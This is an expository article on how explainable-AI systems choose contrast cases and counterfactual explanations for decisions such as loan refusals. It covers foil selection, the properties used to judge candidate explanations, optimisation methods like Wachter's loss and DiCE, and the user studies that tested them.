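# Choosing the contrast cases an AI system shows when it explains a decision

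## What a contrast case is and why one must be chosen

Lenders, employers, courts and hospitals use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a job, parole or a treatment. Many of these models are too complicated for the people affected to follow. Explainable AI is the field that tries to make such decisions understandable. One of its most common kinds of explanation shows the person the model's decision next to an alternative, called the contrast case. The contrast case can be an outcome, such as the approval an applicant did not get, or an input, such as the higher salary that would have led to approval.

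When a bank's model turns down a loan application, the bank can explain the decision by naming a cause or by describing a case in which the model would have approved the loan. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, treat the first as an answer to a "why" question and the second as an answer to a "why not" question. In their example, Alice is ineligible for a loan because she earns $20,000 a year, but she would have been eligible on $35,000. The statement about $35,000 is a counterfactual explanation, which describes how the input would have had to differ for the model to give a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) spelled out the form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Such an explanation lists some variables with the values they had, other values for the same variables, and the score the model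 would have returned with those other values if everything else had stayed constant.

The applicant's question leaves two things open, and one of them is which alternative outcome she has in mind. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research on explanation from philosophy and psychology and concluded that people who ask why P happened mean why P happened rather than Q, where Q is an outcome that did not occur, called the foil. Someone who asks why a program labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle" wants to hear about eight legs instead of six. A refused loan has more than one possible foil, because lenders also set an interest rate. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe a borrower who would only accept a low-interest loan. If the lender tells her how to qualify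 at a high rate, she still doesn't know how to qualify at a low one.

Even when everyone agrees on the foil, many changed inputs would produce it, so a person or an algorithm must also choose which one the applicant sees.

### One refusal, two true explanations

For example, a simple model might approve a loan when salary plus five times savings is at least $225,000. An applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings scores 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = $200,000. Her score is $25,000 too low, so the model refuses her. The table lists four of the changed inputs that would bring her score exactly to the threshold.

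| Change | Salary | Savings | Score | Features changed | Dollars changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More savings | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 | 1 | $5,000 |
| Higher salary | $100,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 | 1 | $25,000 |
| Some of each | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 | 2 | $13,000 |
| Lower salary, much more savings | $50,000 | $35,000 | $225,000 | 2 | $35,000 |

"Had you saved $30,000, you would have got the loan" and "had you earned $100,000, you would have got the loan" are both true, but the first will make an applicant think about her bank balance and the second about her job. There are more than four possibilities, because any rise of *x* dollars in savings reaches the threshold when combined with a change of 25,000 − 5*x* dollars in salary. The last row uses *x* = 10,000, which pairs the extra savings with a pay cut. This describes the model correctly but would be absurd advice.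 In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) discuss this abundance as the "Rashomon problem", named after the film in which several witnesses give different accounts of one event.

### How researchers judge the candidates

Researchers compare changed inputs by a handful of properties, and describing these requires two terms. A feature is an input variable of the model, here salary or savings. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the output switches from one class to another. In the loan model, it is the straight line containing every combination of salary and savings that scores exactly $225,000.

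*Validity* is whether the changed input makes the model give the intended other output. Savings of $29,000 would fail this test because the score would only reach $220,000. *Sparsity* is how few features differ between the original and changed inputs. The first two rows of the table change one feature each, and the last two change both.

*Proximity* is how close the changed input is to the original, and it depends on how one measures distance. In plain dollars, the savings change is nearer, at $5,000 against $25,000. But most people find it harder to save a dollar than to earn one, and if a lender counts a dollar of savings as more than five dollars of salary, the salary change is nearer. Barocas and colleagues illustrate this with two competing lenders that have different training data. One scales its data so that $5,000 of income equals a year in the same job, and the other so that $10,000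 does. The two could give the same applicant different explanations.

In this literature, *plausibility* is a statistical measure of how well the changed input fits the model's training data. *NICE* (2021), a paper on one method for finding counterfactuals, gives a loan example in which applicants wait until they are 140 years old, far outside anything in the data. Whether a person would find a case believable is a separate, psychological matter. *Actionability* is whether the affected person could bring the change about. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* that telling a loan applicant to become ten years younger would be of little use. Actionability also varies from person to person. Warren, Smyth and Keane remark in *“Better” Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand* that another $5,000 of income may be within reach for someone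 on $300,000 but out of reach for someone on $30,000.

These properties narrow the choice without settling it, because they can conflict. *counterfactuals* (2023), a paper on a software package for generating such explanations, describes a conflict between proximity and validity. An input close to the original tends to get a similar prediction, so it may not cross the boundary. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets under common conditions, and no method did best on every measure. Among the methods that explain one decision at a time, those that found the closest cases sometimes produced cases in regions with little training data. Other methods changed the fewest features, and still others did best at producing valid cases that resembled the data.

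Amgoud and Cooper proved that no method can meet certain sets of demands together, so better engineering will not remove all of this. One such set requires that the method always returns an explanation, that the explanation mentions only values the person does not already have, and that those values guarantee a different decision whatever the person's other features. In the loan model, savings of $30,000 fail the third demand, since someone with that much saved and a salary of $50,000 scores only $200,000. Savings of $45,000 would meet it, because they reach the threshold with no salary at all. But if a model approves an applicant only when exactly one of two conditions holds, no new value guarantees approval for an applicant who meets neither. Meeting either condition alone would get her approved, but meeting both would get her refused. A method therefore has to give up one of the three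 demands. The definition that Wachter and colleagues use drops the third, requiring only that the change work for this applicant with everything else held constant.

### What the explanation is for

How the person will use the explanation is a better guide to the choice. Wachter and colleagues distinguish three purposes: understanding why the model reached its decision, contesting the decision, and learning what to change to get a different decision in future, which researchers usually call recourse. A contrast case may serve one of these purposes well and another badly, as the loan applicant's position shows.

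If she wants the loan next year, she needs to know which change would be easiest for her to make. That might be increasing her savings, or her salary if she already has a better-paid job offer.

Suppose instead that the bank recorded her savings incorrectly and she actually had $32,000 when she applied. With the correct figure, she scores $235,000 and gets the loan. The savings explanation would lead her to the error, while the salary explanation would lead her to look for another job. Wachter and colleagues stress the use of explanations to find errors, because a person who does not know which data mattered would have to check everything the bank holds on her.

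The contrast case that helps someone contest a decision as discriminatory differs even more from the one that helps with recourse. Huang and Grote observe that the features a decision-maker must not use, such as race, gender and age, are usually hard to change, whereas recourse requires features that a person can change. They conclude that one counterfactual cannot be expected to serve both purposes. In their example, a rejected job applicant, Kenji, would have got the job with one more year of experience, and that is the smallest change. He would also have got it if he were white. That is useless to him as advice, but it gives him strong grounds for complaint, and Huang and Grote argue that he should be free to rely on it even though a smaller change exists. It is hard to see why the size of the change should determine which complaints he may bring.

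Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance-test score. They then looked for the smallest changes that would have given each of five students an average prediction. For the two black students, those changes included changing their race to white as well as changing their test score, while for the three white students race stayed the same. Wachter and colleagues warn that although a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the prediction depended on race, one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. A loan model with a hidden penalty for one ethnic group would still yield true explanations about savings and salary, and an applicant who saw only those would not learn of the penalty.

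Someone who understands the model can predict what it will decide for other applicants, and researchers test understanding by measuring how accurate those predictions are. Either loan explanation alone helps the applicant only a little with this. From the two together, the applicant can work out that $5,000 of savings has the same effect on the decision as $25,000 of salary, so each dollar of savings counts as much as five dollars of salary.

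### Why not show them all, and who picks

The bank could give the applicant a list of explanations, since several are more informative than one. Wachter and colleagues favour a varied set in many situations, partly because the nearest change may involve something the person cannot alter. But Miller found that people seldom expect the complete cause of an event and are used to hearing one or two causes picked out of many. The list can also become very long. Huang and Grote imagine a model that rejects an applicant but would have accepted her if she had been a white man, though not if only her race or only her gender had been different. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires checking combinations of suspect features, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features.

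Lenders have their own reason to keep the list short. Barocas and colleagues argue that enough explanations will eventually reveal the model. An applicant can work out the whole loan rule from two explanations if they know that the rule is a weighted sum and that both changes land exactly on the threshold.

Someone therefore has to choose the contrast case, and it is usually the party that made the decision. Barocas and colleagues worry that a lender could explain how to qualify for whichever interest rate brings it the most profit. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) argues that having many explanations to choose from may do good when both sides want the same thing, but that when their interests diverge, the provider has an incentive to pick the one that suits it. This argument from incentives does not establish how often lenders behave that way. As a remedy, Huang and Grote propose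 letting the affected person ask the model a limited number of her own "what if" questions.

Existing law also leaves a good deal of room for choice. Barocas and colleagues describe the notices that American lenders must send to refused applicants, which in practice give up to four specific reasons. The official guidance suggests two ways of finding these reasons, and neither refers to the decision boundary. One is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed. Suppose those people average $95,000 in salary and $26,000 in savings. Our applicant's score is $20,000 below theirs on salary and $5,000 below on savings, so the notice would name her salary, although the smallest change in dollars that would get her approved is to her savings.

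### Where the approach came from

Contrast cases of this kind predate the current interest in them. Researchers in case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that handles a new problem by retrieving recorded ones, looked for nearest unlike neighbours, the closest recorded cases with a different outcome. Warren and colleagues trace today's counterfactuals to that work and to "inverse classification", the search for a change that moves an input into a desired class. Wachter and colleagues name as their closest predecessors in machine learning Martens and Provost, who looked for the words one would have to remove from a web page to stop a classifier from labelling it "adult".

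A 2017 proposal by Wachter and colleagues set off the current wave of research on counterfactual explanations. They wrote it during a dispute over whether the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They read it as giving no binding right, and offered counterfactuals as explanations an institution could provide anyway, without disclosing how its model works. They also recast the search for a counterfactual as an optimisation problem, in which a computer constructs an artificial case close to the original instead of retrieving a real one. In 2020, Verma and colleagues reviewed 39 papers that presented algorithms of this type. Warren and colleagues later put the number of methods above 100, and reported that only about a fifth had been tested on users.

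Miller's review, from the same year as the proposal, covered the psychology. He surveyed more than 250 publications and complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. Byrne (2019), in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, applied the psychology of reasoning to counterfactuals and cautioned that some help people understand a system more than others do.

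## Choosing the outcome to contrast with

The right explanation for a refused applicant depends on which loan she had in mind. Suppose the bank in the earlier example lends at a high interest rate to applicants who score at least $225,000 and at a low rate to those who score at least $250,000. The applicant would have needed $30,000 in savings for the high-rate loan and $35,000 for the low-rate one.

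### Fact and foil

In the question "why P rather than Q?", the philosopher Peter Lipton called P the fact and Q the foil. He argued in 1990 that a good answer gives a difference between the two, consisting of a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding cause of Q. The psychologist Denis Hilton argued in the same year that people explain why a puzzling event happened in one case and not in some contrast case. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, draws on this literature to give two reasons why people ask questions in this form. People usually ask when something has surprised them, so the foil shows what they expected. The question is also easier to answer, because the explainer can leave out everything that P and Q have in common.

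Miller's example is a program that recognises small animals from five features.

| Animal | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | No | 8 | No | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | No | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

Suppose the program labels a picture "bee". Someone who expected "fly" needs to hear that the animal has a stinger and that it has four wings instead of two. Someone who expected "beetle" also needs to hear that it has five eyes, since a beetle in this table has two. A spider differs from a bee in all five features, so someone who expected "spider" needs to hear about all of them. The six legs belong only in the answer about spiders, because beetles and flies have six legs too.

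Another philosopher, Dennis Temple, had objected in 1988 that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?", which would make foils unnecessary. Lipton replied that an explainer would then have to give the causes of both P and Q's absence, when people are content with much less. The table supports his reply. Someone who knows only how many wings the animal has can explain why the program answered "bee" rather than "fly", but not why it answered "bee". This partial answer may satisfy the person asking, but changing only the number of wings would not make the program answer "fly". An animal with a stinger and two wings matches no row of the table, so the program would label it "unknown".

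### Two kinds of contrastive question

Miller used structural models to define Lipton's idea formally. A structural model is a set of variables with equations that calculate each variable's value from the values of others. Setting a variable to a new value and recalculating the rest shows what would have happened. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl had already used these models to define a cause. Roughly, a set of facts causes an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred had those facts been different, and if no fact in the set could be left out.

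Miller defines the cause of "P rather than Q" as a pair of lists. The first contains actual values that form part of a cause of P. The second contains other values of the same variables, which would form part of a cause of Q in some situation the model allows. No value may appear in both lists, and the lists must cover every variable that differs in this way. For "bee rather than fly", the first list is a stinger and four wings, and the second is no stinger and two wings. Miller proves that putting all the values from the second list into the model produces Q, the foil, so the answer passes the test of validity.

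The explanation can be shorter than the cause because it omits what the person already knows. In one of Miller's examples, a planning program chose one action over another because it was pursuing a first goal and not a second. Someone who already knows it was pursuing the first goal only needs to hear that it wasn't pursuing the second.

A foil can also be an outcome that did happen, but in a different case. Miller calls the resulting question, "why this output here but that one there?", bi-factual. An applicant asks one when she wants to know why the bank refused her but approved her neighbour. Miller cites a study of intensive-care clinicians, some of whom wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms, though not necessarily the same diagnosis. The answer again consists of differences, but the explainer can find them in two real records instead of constructing an imaginary case.

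Bi-factual questions can also be about two versions of a model. If a bank refuses someone in March and approves an identical application in September, the explanation is that the bank changed its rule, since her salary and savings were the same both times. A person can even ask why two different cases received the same outcome. When Miller wrote, he knew of no work in explainable AI that addressed bi-factual questions.

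### Finding a foil that the person has not named

The simplest method is to let the user choose the outcome. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, let its users ask why it had not done something else. But asking adds a step, and people may not know which outcomes are available, as when a loan applicant has never heard of the low-rate loan.

A second method contrasts the decision with the runner-up, the outcome the model came closest to giving instead. This method requires no knowledge of the person, so it may choose an outcome she doesn't care about. Suppose an applicant earns $75,000, has $31,000 in savings and so scores $230,000, which gets her the high-rate loan. The bank would have refused her if she had saved just over $1,000 less, while she would have needed another $4,000 in savings to get the low rate. Refusal is therefore the runner-up, but she probably wants to know why she didn't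 get the low rate.

A third method uses the outcome the person expected. Sometimes people expect things to be normal. Someone who asks why a barn burned down, for example, is usually comparing it with ordinary barns, which don't burn down. In *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*, Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023) estimated expectations from data. They took a feature of the case and looked up how often each outcome occurs among recorded cases that share it. If one outcome is the most common in that group, and more common there than in the data as a whole, a person could reasonably expect it.

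One model decides which children get a nursery place. It gave priority to a child who already had good childcare. One might expect such a child to go on the waiting list, since 54% of children with good childcare do and 11% get priority. The explanation first stated this likely expectation and then said it was wrong because children in average health whose parents have challenging jobs almost always get priority, even if they have good childcare.

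Maruf and colleagues compared explanations like this with plain ones that gave only the rule the model had followed. They analysed answers from 83 people. About half saw nursery cases, and the others saw predictions of which customers would leave a telephone company. Each person guessed the outcome before seeing the model's prediction and the two explanations. People generally rated the explanations that addressed an expectation at least as highly as the plain ones, and valued them most when their guess had been wrong. However, participants saw the percentages before they guessed, which may have created the expectations that the explanations corrected. Maruf and colleagues do not claim to have captured what users really expect.

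### Predicting what the person would have chosen

When a system advises someone who makes the decision herself, the natural foil is the choice she would have made without the advice. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, built a system that predicts this choice. They criticise the runner-up method because it reflects how the model represents the task, which may differ from how people understand it.

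Their participants had to pick the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. One such person, Natalie, is 62 and retired, exercises little, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system recommends pilates. It also predicts that many people would choose resistance training, so it explains that resistance training may build more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility.

The system scores each exercise by how well it suits the person's fitness, goals and preferences. It has two sets of weights for these factors, one learned from an exercise scientist's rankings and the other from online workers' choices. The system recommends the exercise that scores highest under the expert's weights. The foil is whichever other exercise scores highest under the workers' weights. The system then uses the expert's weights to compare the two exercises feature by feature and find where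 each is better, and a language model puts the differences into sentences.

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 American adults online, excluded those who answered too quickly or carelessly, and analysed the remaining 628. Participants made five choices alone, then fourteen with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The researchers measured skill by performance on the last five choices, adjusted for performance on the first five.

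| Help received | Correct afterwards, alone | Correct during the fourteen choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 31% |
| Advice with reasons for it | 39% | 58% |
| Advice contrasted with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Advice contrasted with the participant's own choice, entered first | 43% | 57% |
| Advice contrasted with the predicted choice | 47% | 56% |

Contrasting the advice with the predicted choice improved people's skill by eight percentage points more than giving reasons alone (p = 0.02). Their accuracy while the help was available did not fall significantly.

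The evidence that the improvement came from having the right foil is weaker. The predicted foil beat the random one by six points, which was not quite significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that a random exercise was often a sensible suggestion, so the comparison may understate how much the foil matters. They did not test the runner-up as a foil, so the experiment doesn't show whether predicting people's choices works better than that easier method.

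Asking people for their own choice first gives the system the exact foil, but it did not produce significantly more learning than predicting the choice. Participants who had to choose before seeing the advice also felt less competent, less free to decide, and less connected to the AI. For this task, a rough prediction of what most people would choose was good enough.

The contrasts did not protect people from bad advice. The system deliberately gave wrong advice on four of the fourteen choices, and participants followed it 58% of the time whether they saw the predicted contrast or only reasons. On those four choices, people with AI help were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. These errors were hard to catch because, by design, the predicted foil was also wrong whenever the advice was wrong. The experiment covered only one task, and it tested skill immediately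 afterwards, so it is unknown whether the gains last.

### Better outcomes and worse ones

A foil can be better or worse than the actual outcome. In *For Better or Worse*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023) compared the two kinds in an online game about feeding a pack of aliens. In each of twelve rounds, players chose up to six of each of five plants, and a model calculated how many aliens the pack gained or lost. The pack grew faster with more of one plant, up to five, if players also chose one or two of a certain other plant, but players did not know this rule.

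Kuhl and colleagues recruited 161 people to play a game in which they chose plant mixtures to increase their number of aliens, and analysed the games of 158. After every second round, one group saw mixtures that would have given a better result, another saw mixtures that would have given a worse one, and a third saw one of each. A fourth group got no explanation and saw only its own past choices. From round four, players who saw better outcomes had significantly more aliens than the no-explanation group. They were ahead of the worse-outcome group from round seven and of the mixed group from round eight. The mixed group had more aliens than the no-explanation group over the last five rounds. Seeing only worse outcomes gave no significant advantage over seeing no explanation.

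Kuhl and colleagues suggest that an explanation works best when it matches the direction of the person's goal, which psychologists call regulatory fit. A simpler possibility is that showing a better mixture gives the player something to copy. The mixed group received half as many of these hints, which could account for its middling results.

A quiz after the game tested whether players had learned which plants mattered. The better-outcome group averaged 6.6 correct answers out of ten and the worse-outcome group 5.2, so seeing better outcomes seems to have taught players more. But the group without explanations averaged 6.7. That figure is probably too high, because many in this group answered "I do not know", which excluded them from the analysis. The game is therefore good evidence that showing better outcomes helps people perform, but weaker evidence that it helps them understand. All four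 groups rated their feedback about equally, which Kuhl named as one of the study's surprises in an interview, AIhub's *Counterfactuals in explainable AI* (2023).

People also seem to dislike being told how things could have gone worse. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) showed people pairs of explanations, each with a counterfactual and a ranking of the features that had mattered most, and asked which one a fictional consumer would prefer. In the first study, with 216 people, a ranking of the features that had counted towards the decision was clearly more popular than a counterfactual for explaining why someone saw an advertisement.

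A second study, with 960 people, compared approved and refused loans, some for laptops and some for houses. Counterfactuals were significantly less popular than rankings after an approval. The difference disappeared after a refusal, but counterfactuals did not become the favourite. Ramon and colleagues had predicted a shift in this direction because people tend to prefer thinking about positive information. A counterfactual shows approved applicants how they might have been refused, and refused applicants how they might have been approved. The formats differed in other ways, including their use of graphics and double negatives, so the direction of the contrast may not fully explain the results. People may also prefer a format that is not the most helpful to them.

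Worse outcomes are useful contrasts when someone has something to lose. In a second experiment, Maruf and colleagues asked 89 people to imagine being patients whose risk of heart disease a model had predicted. Participants received a goal (to understand, change or keep the prediction) and then chose follow-up questions. For all three goals, they most often asked which changes would lead to the other prediction. The patient whose goal was to keep the prediction had a low risk, so participants with that goal were asking what would make it high. Kuhl and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne on drink-driving and handling chemicals. People's own decisions agreed more with the model's predictions after explanations that pointed to a worse outcome, although the experiment was not designed to test this.

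### Which foil to use

These findings suggest a different foil for each situation. If more than one row applies, an outcome that the person names should take priority.

| Situation | Outcome to contrast with |
|---|---|
| The person names another outcome | That outcome |
| The person points to another case | The outcome of that case, using its real record |
| The person did not get what she wanted | The outcome she was seeking |
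| The person got what she wanted and could lose it | The worse outcome she is most at risk of |
| The person got what she wanted and is only curious | Possibly none, since a list of the main reasons may suit her better |
| The system is advising someone who will decide | The choice she would probably make alone |
| The prediction contradicts the person's guess | Her guess, with the reason it was wrong |
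| Nothing is known about the person | The runner-up, named openly so that she can correct it |

The first two rows follow from the meaning of the question. Of the rest, the runner-up row has no experiments behind it, and each of the others has one or two. The advice about wrong guesses is particularly uncertain. Ramon and colleagues describe a study by Maria Riveiro and Serge Thill in which neither ordinary nor counterfactual explanations seemed suitable when a system's output contradicted people's expectations. The nursery explanations may have done better because they spelled out what the person had probably expected and why it did not happen.

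An explanation can be true even if it uses the wrong foil, so checking its accuracy will not reveal the mistake. Miller retells a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly told a journalist that he robbed banks because "that's where the money is". His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than something else, but the journalist wanted to know why he was a robber at all. People who get an answer like this usually repeat the question or say they already knew that.

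Comparing the features in the explanation with the outcome the person had in mind can also show whether the foil is right. If she expected "fly" and the explanation gives the animal's six legs instead of eight as the reason, the foil is wrong, because a fly also has six legs. If the model could never have produced the outcome she names, Miller argues that the explanation should include that fact instead of a contrast.

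Contrasting with the wrong outcome does the most harm when someone acts on the explanation. An applicant who wanted the low-rate loan might spend a year raising her savings to $30,000, only for the bank to offer her the high-rate one.

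## Finding the smallest change by optimisation

Once an explainer has chosen the foil, she needs a changed input that produces it. She could work one out by hand for a loan model with two features, but with fifty features she needs an algorithm. Wachter and colleagues reused the algorithms that train models. In training, these algorithms adjust the model until its outputs on a fixed set of data come close to the right answers. To find a counterfactual, they keep the model fixed and adjust the input until the output comes close to the intended one.

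### The loss and the search

The algorithm looks for the input with the lowest *loss*, a number that measures how bad a candidate is:

loss = λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the candidate, f(x′) is the model's output for the candidate, and y′ is the target output. The first term is the squared difference between f(x′) and y′, multiplied by a weight, λ (lambda). The second term is the distance between the candidate and the original. The output has to be a number, such as a score or a probability, because the word "refused" doesn't show how close a candidate is to approval.

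The applicant in the earlier example earns $75,000, has $25,000 in savings and has a score $25,000 below the threshold for a loan. To keep the numbers simple, we define the prediction error as the fraction of that gap that remains, so it starts at 1 and reaches 0 at the threshold. We count $20,000 of salary or $5,000 of savings as one unit of distance.

Suppose the search starts from her real application with λ set to 1. The algorithm calculates the gradient, which shows how fast the loss would rise or fall if each feature changed slightly. It then moves each feature in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the first step adds $500 to her savings and $1,200 to her salary. After five steps, her savings have risen by about $1,400 and her salary by about $2,600. Her salary then starts to fall, because the remaining error is too small to outweigh the distance that a higher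 salary adds. The lowest loss is at her original salary with savings of $27,500.

The bank would still refuse her at that point, since her score would be $212,500. Closing the rest of the gap would add more to the distance than it would take off the error. The algorithm therefore raises λ, which gives the error more weight, and searches again.

| λ | Savings with the lowest loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
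| 0.4 | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| 1 | $27,500 | $212,500 |
| 10 | $29,750 | $223,750 |
| 100 | $29,975 | $224,875 |

When λ is 0.4, the penalty for missing the target is too small to justify any change. As λ rises, the score approaches $225,000 without reaching it. Wachter and colleagues stop when the output is close enough. In a test on diabetes data, they asked for a risk score of 0.5 and reported inputs that scored 0.51. An explainer who needs the decision to flip can aim slightly past the threshold. If the target were $226,000, a λ of 100 would bring the applicant's score to $225,875, and the bank would approve her.

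The loss for a complicated model can have several low points, and an algorithm that only moves downhill may stop at one that isn't the lowest. Wachter and colleagues therefore repeat the search from several random starting values and keep the best result. They suggest that the other low points can serve as additional explanations.

### How the scaling picks the explanation

The units of distance in this example come from the formula that Wachter and colleagues recommend. It divides the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and adds up the results. The MAD measures how much a feature varies between people. If five customers have savings of $10,000, $20,000, $25,000, $30,000 and $90,000, the median is $25,000. Their distances from the median are $15,000, $5,000, $0, $5,000 and $65,000, and the median of those distances, $5,000, is the MAD. The customer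 with $90,000 barely affects the MAD but pushes the standard deviation, a more common measure of spread, above $28,000.

Suppose the MAD for salary is $20,000. The table gives the distance, for two savings MADs, of four changes that would each bring the applicant exactly to the threshold.

| Change | Distance if the savings MAD is $5,000 | Distance if the savings MAD is $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 more savings | 1.00 | 2.50 |
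| $25,000 more salary | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| $10,000 more salary and $3,000 more savings | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| $25,000 less salary and $10,000 more savings | 3.25 | 6.25 |

The smallest change is to her savings when the savings MAD is above $4,000, as in the $5,000 column, and to her salary when it is below $4,000, as in the $2,000 column. The two columns differ only in how much other customers' savings vary, so that variation determines which explanation the applicant gets.

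This scaling counts a change as small if people commonly differ by that much. But a feature that varies a lot between people may still be hard for any one person to change. Savings might vary widely because some customers inherited money, which doesn't help an applicant who didn't. The formula also fails when more than half of the customers share a value, such as no savings, because the MAD is then zero. Wachter and colleagues offer the formula only as a sensible first choice, to be refined for each task.

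Wachter and colleagues' model, which predicts law students' first-year grades, shows what happens without scaling. One student had an earlier grade average of 2.7 and an entrance-test score of 18.3. With unscaled squared differences, the search returned an impossible grade average of 8.4 and a test score of 20.6. Grade averages cover a much narrower range than test scores, so even this change in grades counted as a short distance. Dividing the squared differences by each feature's spread gave a grade average of 2.9 and a test score of 34.1. The MAD formula left the grade average at 2.7 and raised only the test score, to 34.9.

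### Why this distance tends to change few features

Minimising the sum of absolute differences, called the L1 or Manhattan distance, tends to leave most features unchanged. In the loan example, one unit of savings closes the whole gap, while one unit of salary closes four fifths of it. These rates are the same for the last dollar as for the first, so replacing some of the extra savings with extra salary never reduces the distance. With squared differences, the first small change in any feature adds almost nothing to the total and each further change adds more, so spreading the change across features gives the smallest total. The applicant would then need about $9,800 more salary and about $3,000 more savings.

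In practice, the L1 distance doesn't reliably limit the changes to a few features. *FlowCF* (Panagiotou and Ntoutsi, 2026) compared seven methods on 1,000 cases from each of six datasets, and Wachter's method changed every numerical feature in every case. One reason is that gradient steps tend to jump back and forth across a feature's original value instead of landing exactly on it. This overshooting would explain only tiny changes, though. The average change was 1.1 standard deviations, so many of the searches probably stopped well short of the smallest change.

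Panagiotou and Ntoutsi's own method, FlowCF, trains one network to move cases from one class towards similar cases in the other. A second network has a gate for each feature, and a feature whose gate is closed keeps exactly its original value. FlowCF changed 29% of numerical features, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations, and 94% of its counterfactuals were valid. But it changed 39% of categorical features, such as occupation, compared with 15% for DiCE, the method that changed the fewest.

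### Finding several different counterfactuals at once

*Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) introduced DiCE, which searches for a set of counterfactuals together. Random restarts can also produce several counterfactuals, but these may be nearly identical. DiCE's loss adds the average prediction penalty to half the average distance from the original, then subtracts a diversity score.

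The diversity score is the determinant of a table that compares every pair of counterfactuals in the set. Each entry is 1/(1 + D), where D is the distance between that pair. DiCE calculates D by averaging the MAD-scaled differences over the features. For a set of two, the score is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is zero if the counterfactuals are identical and approaches one as they move apart. For the loan applicant, with a savings MAD of $5,000, the pair "$30,000 in savings" and "$100,000 in salary" has a D of 1.125 and a diversity score of 0.78. The pair "$30,000 in savings" and "$30,500 in savings" scores 0.09.

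In DiCE, Mothilal and colleagues also replaced the squared prediction error with a hinge loss. If the target is a 100% probability of approval, minimising a squared error keeps changing the candidate long after the model has approved it. The hinge loss falls to zero once the probability of approval reaches about 73%, so the applicant doesn't see a larger change than she needs.

Categorical features are awkward to optimise because nothing lies halfway between renting and owning a home. DiCE gives each option its own column and lets the columns take any value between 0 and 1 during the search, with a heavy penalty if they don't add up to 1. At the end, it picks the option with the highest value. If renting has 0.2, a mortgage 0.3 and outright ownership 0.5, the counterfactual shows outright ownership. When DiCE measures distance, any change of category counts as 1, so a doctorate is as far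 from a high-school diploma as a bachelor's degree is. In *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, Van Looveren and Klaise (2019) instead estimate how similar the categories are, either from the model's predictions or from the other features, and place them along a line with similar categories close together.

DiCE has an optional last step that makes the explanation shorter. It restores slightly changed numerical features to their original values, one at a time, as long as the decision stays flipped.

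Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 cases from each of four datasets. Nearly all of its counterfactuals were valid and different from one another, even when they asked for ten at a time. On a dataset of bail decisions, none of the other methods they tried on the same model could produce more than six such counterfactuals for any case. But to cover more options, DiCE had to include some counterfactuals that were further from the original case.

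They also tested whether the counterfactuals would help someone predict the model's other decisions, using a simple program in place of a person. The program gave each new case the outcome of the most similar example it had seen. In most settings, it predicted better with DiCE's examples than LIME did, an established method that approximates the model with a simple formula near the case. But on most datasets it did about as well with counterfactuals from searches that ignored diversity. Diversity gives people more options to act on, but this test offers little evidence that it helps them understand the model.

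### When the smallest change describes an impossible person

A model gives an output for any input, including impossible ones. Mazzine and Martens (2021), in *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data*, give the examples of a person with two blood types and a person with a negative age. Wachter's loss has no term that excludes such inputs. In the law-school data, race was coded as 0 for white students and 1 for black students, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues solved this by searching once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then keeping the closer result. This is manageable for one binary feature, but each additional one doubles the number of searches.

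Sometimes a counterfactual combines values that are each possible alone but impossible together. More than a third of the DiCE counterfactuals that changed a person's education were infeasible, mostly because the person gained a degree without getting older. Other combinations are possible but rare. *P²CE* (2026) gives the example of a young person with large investments. Van Looveren and Klaise describe a house that a model values at under £500,000. Adding bedrooms without adding floor space raises the valuation above that figure, but the result doesn't resemble other houses in the higher price range.

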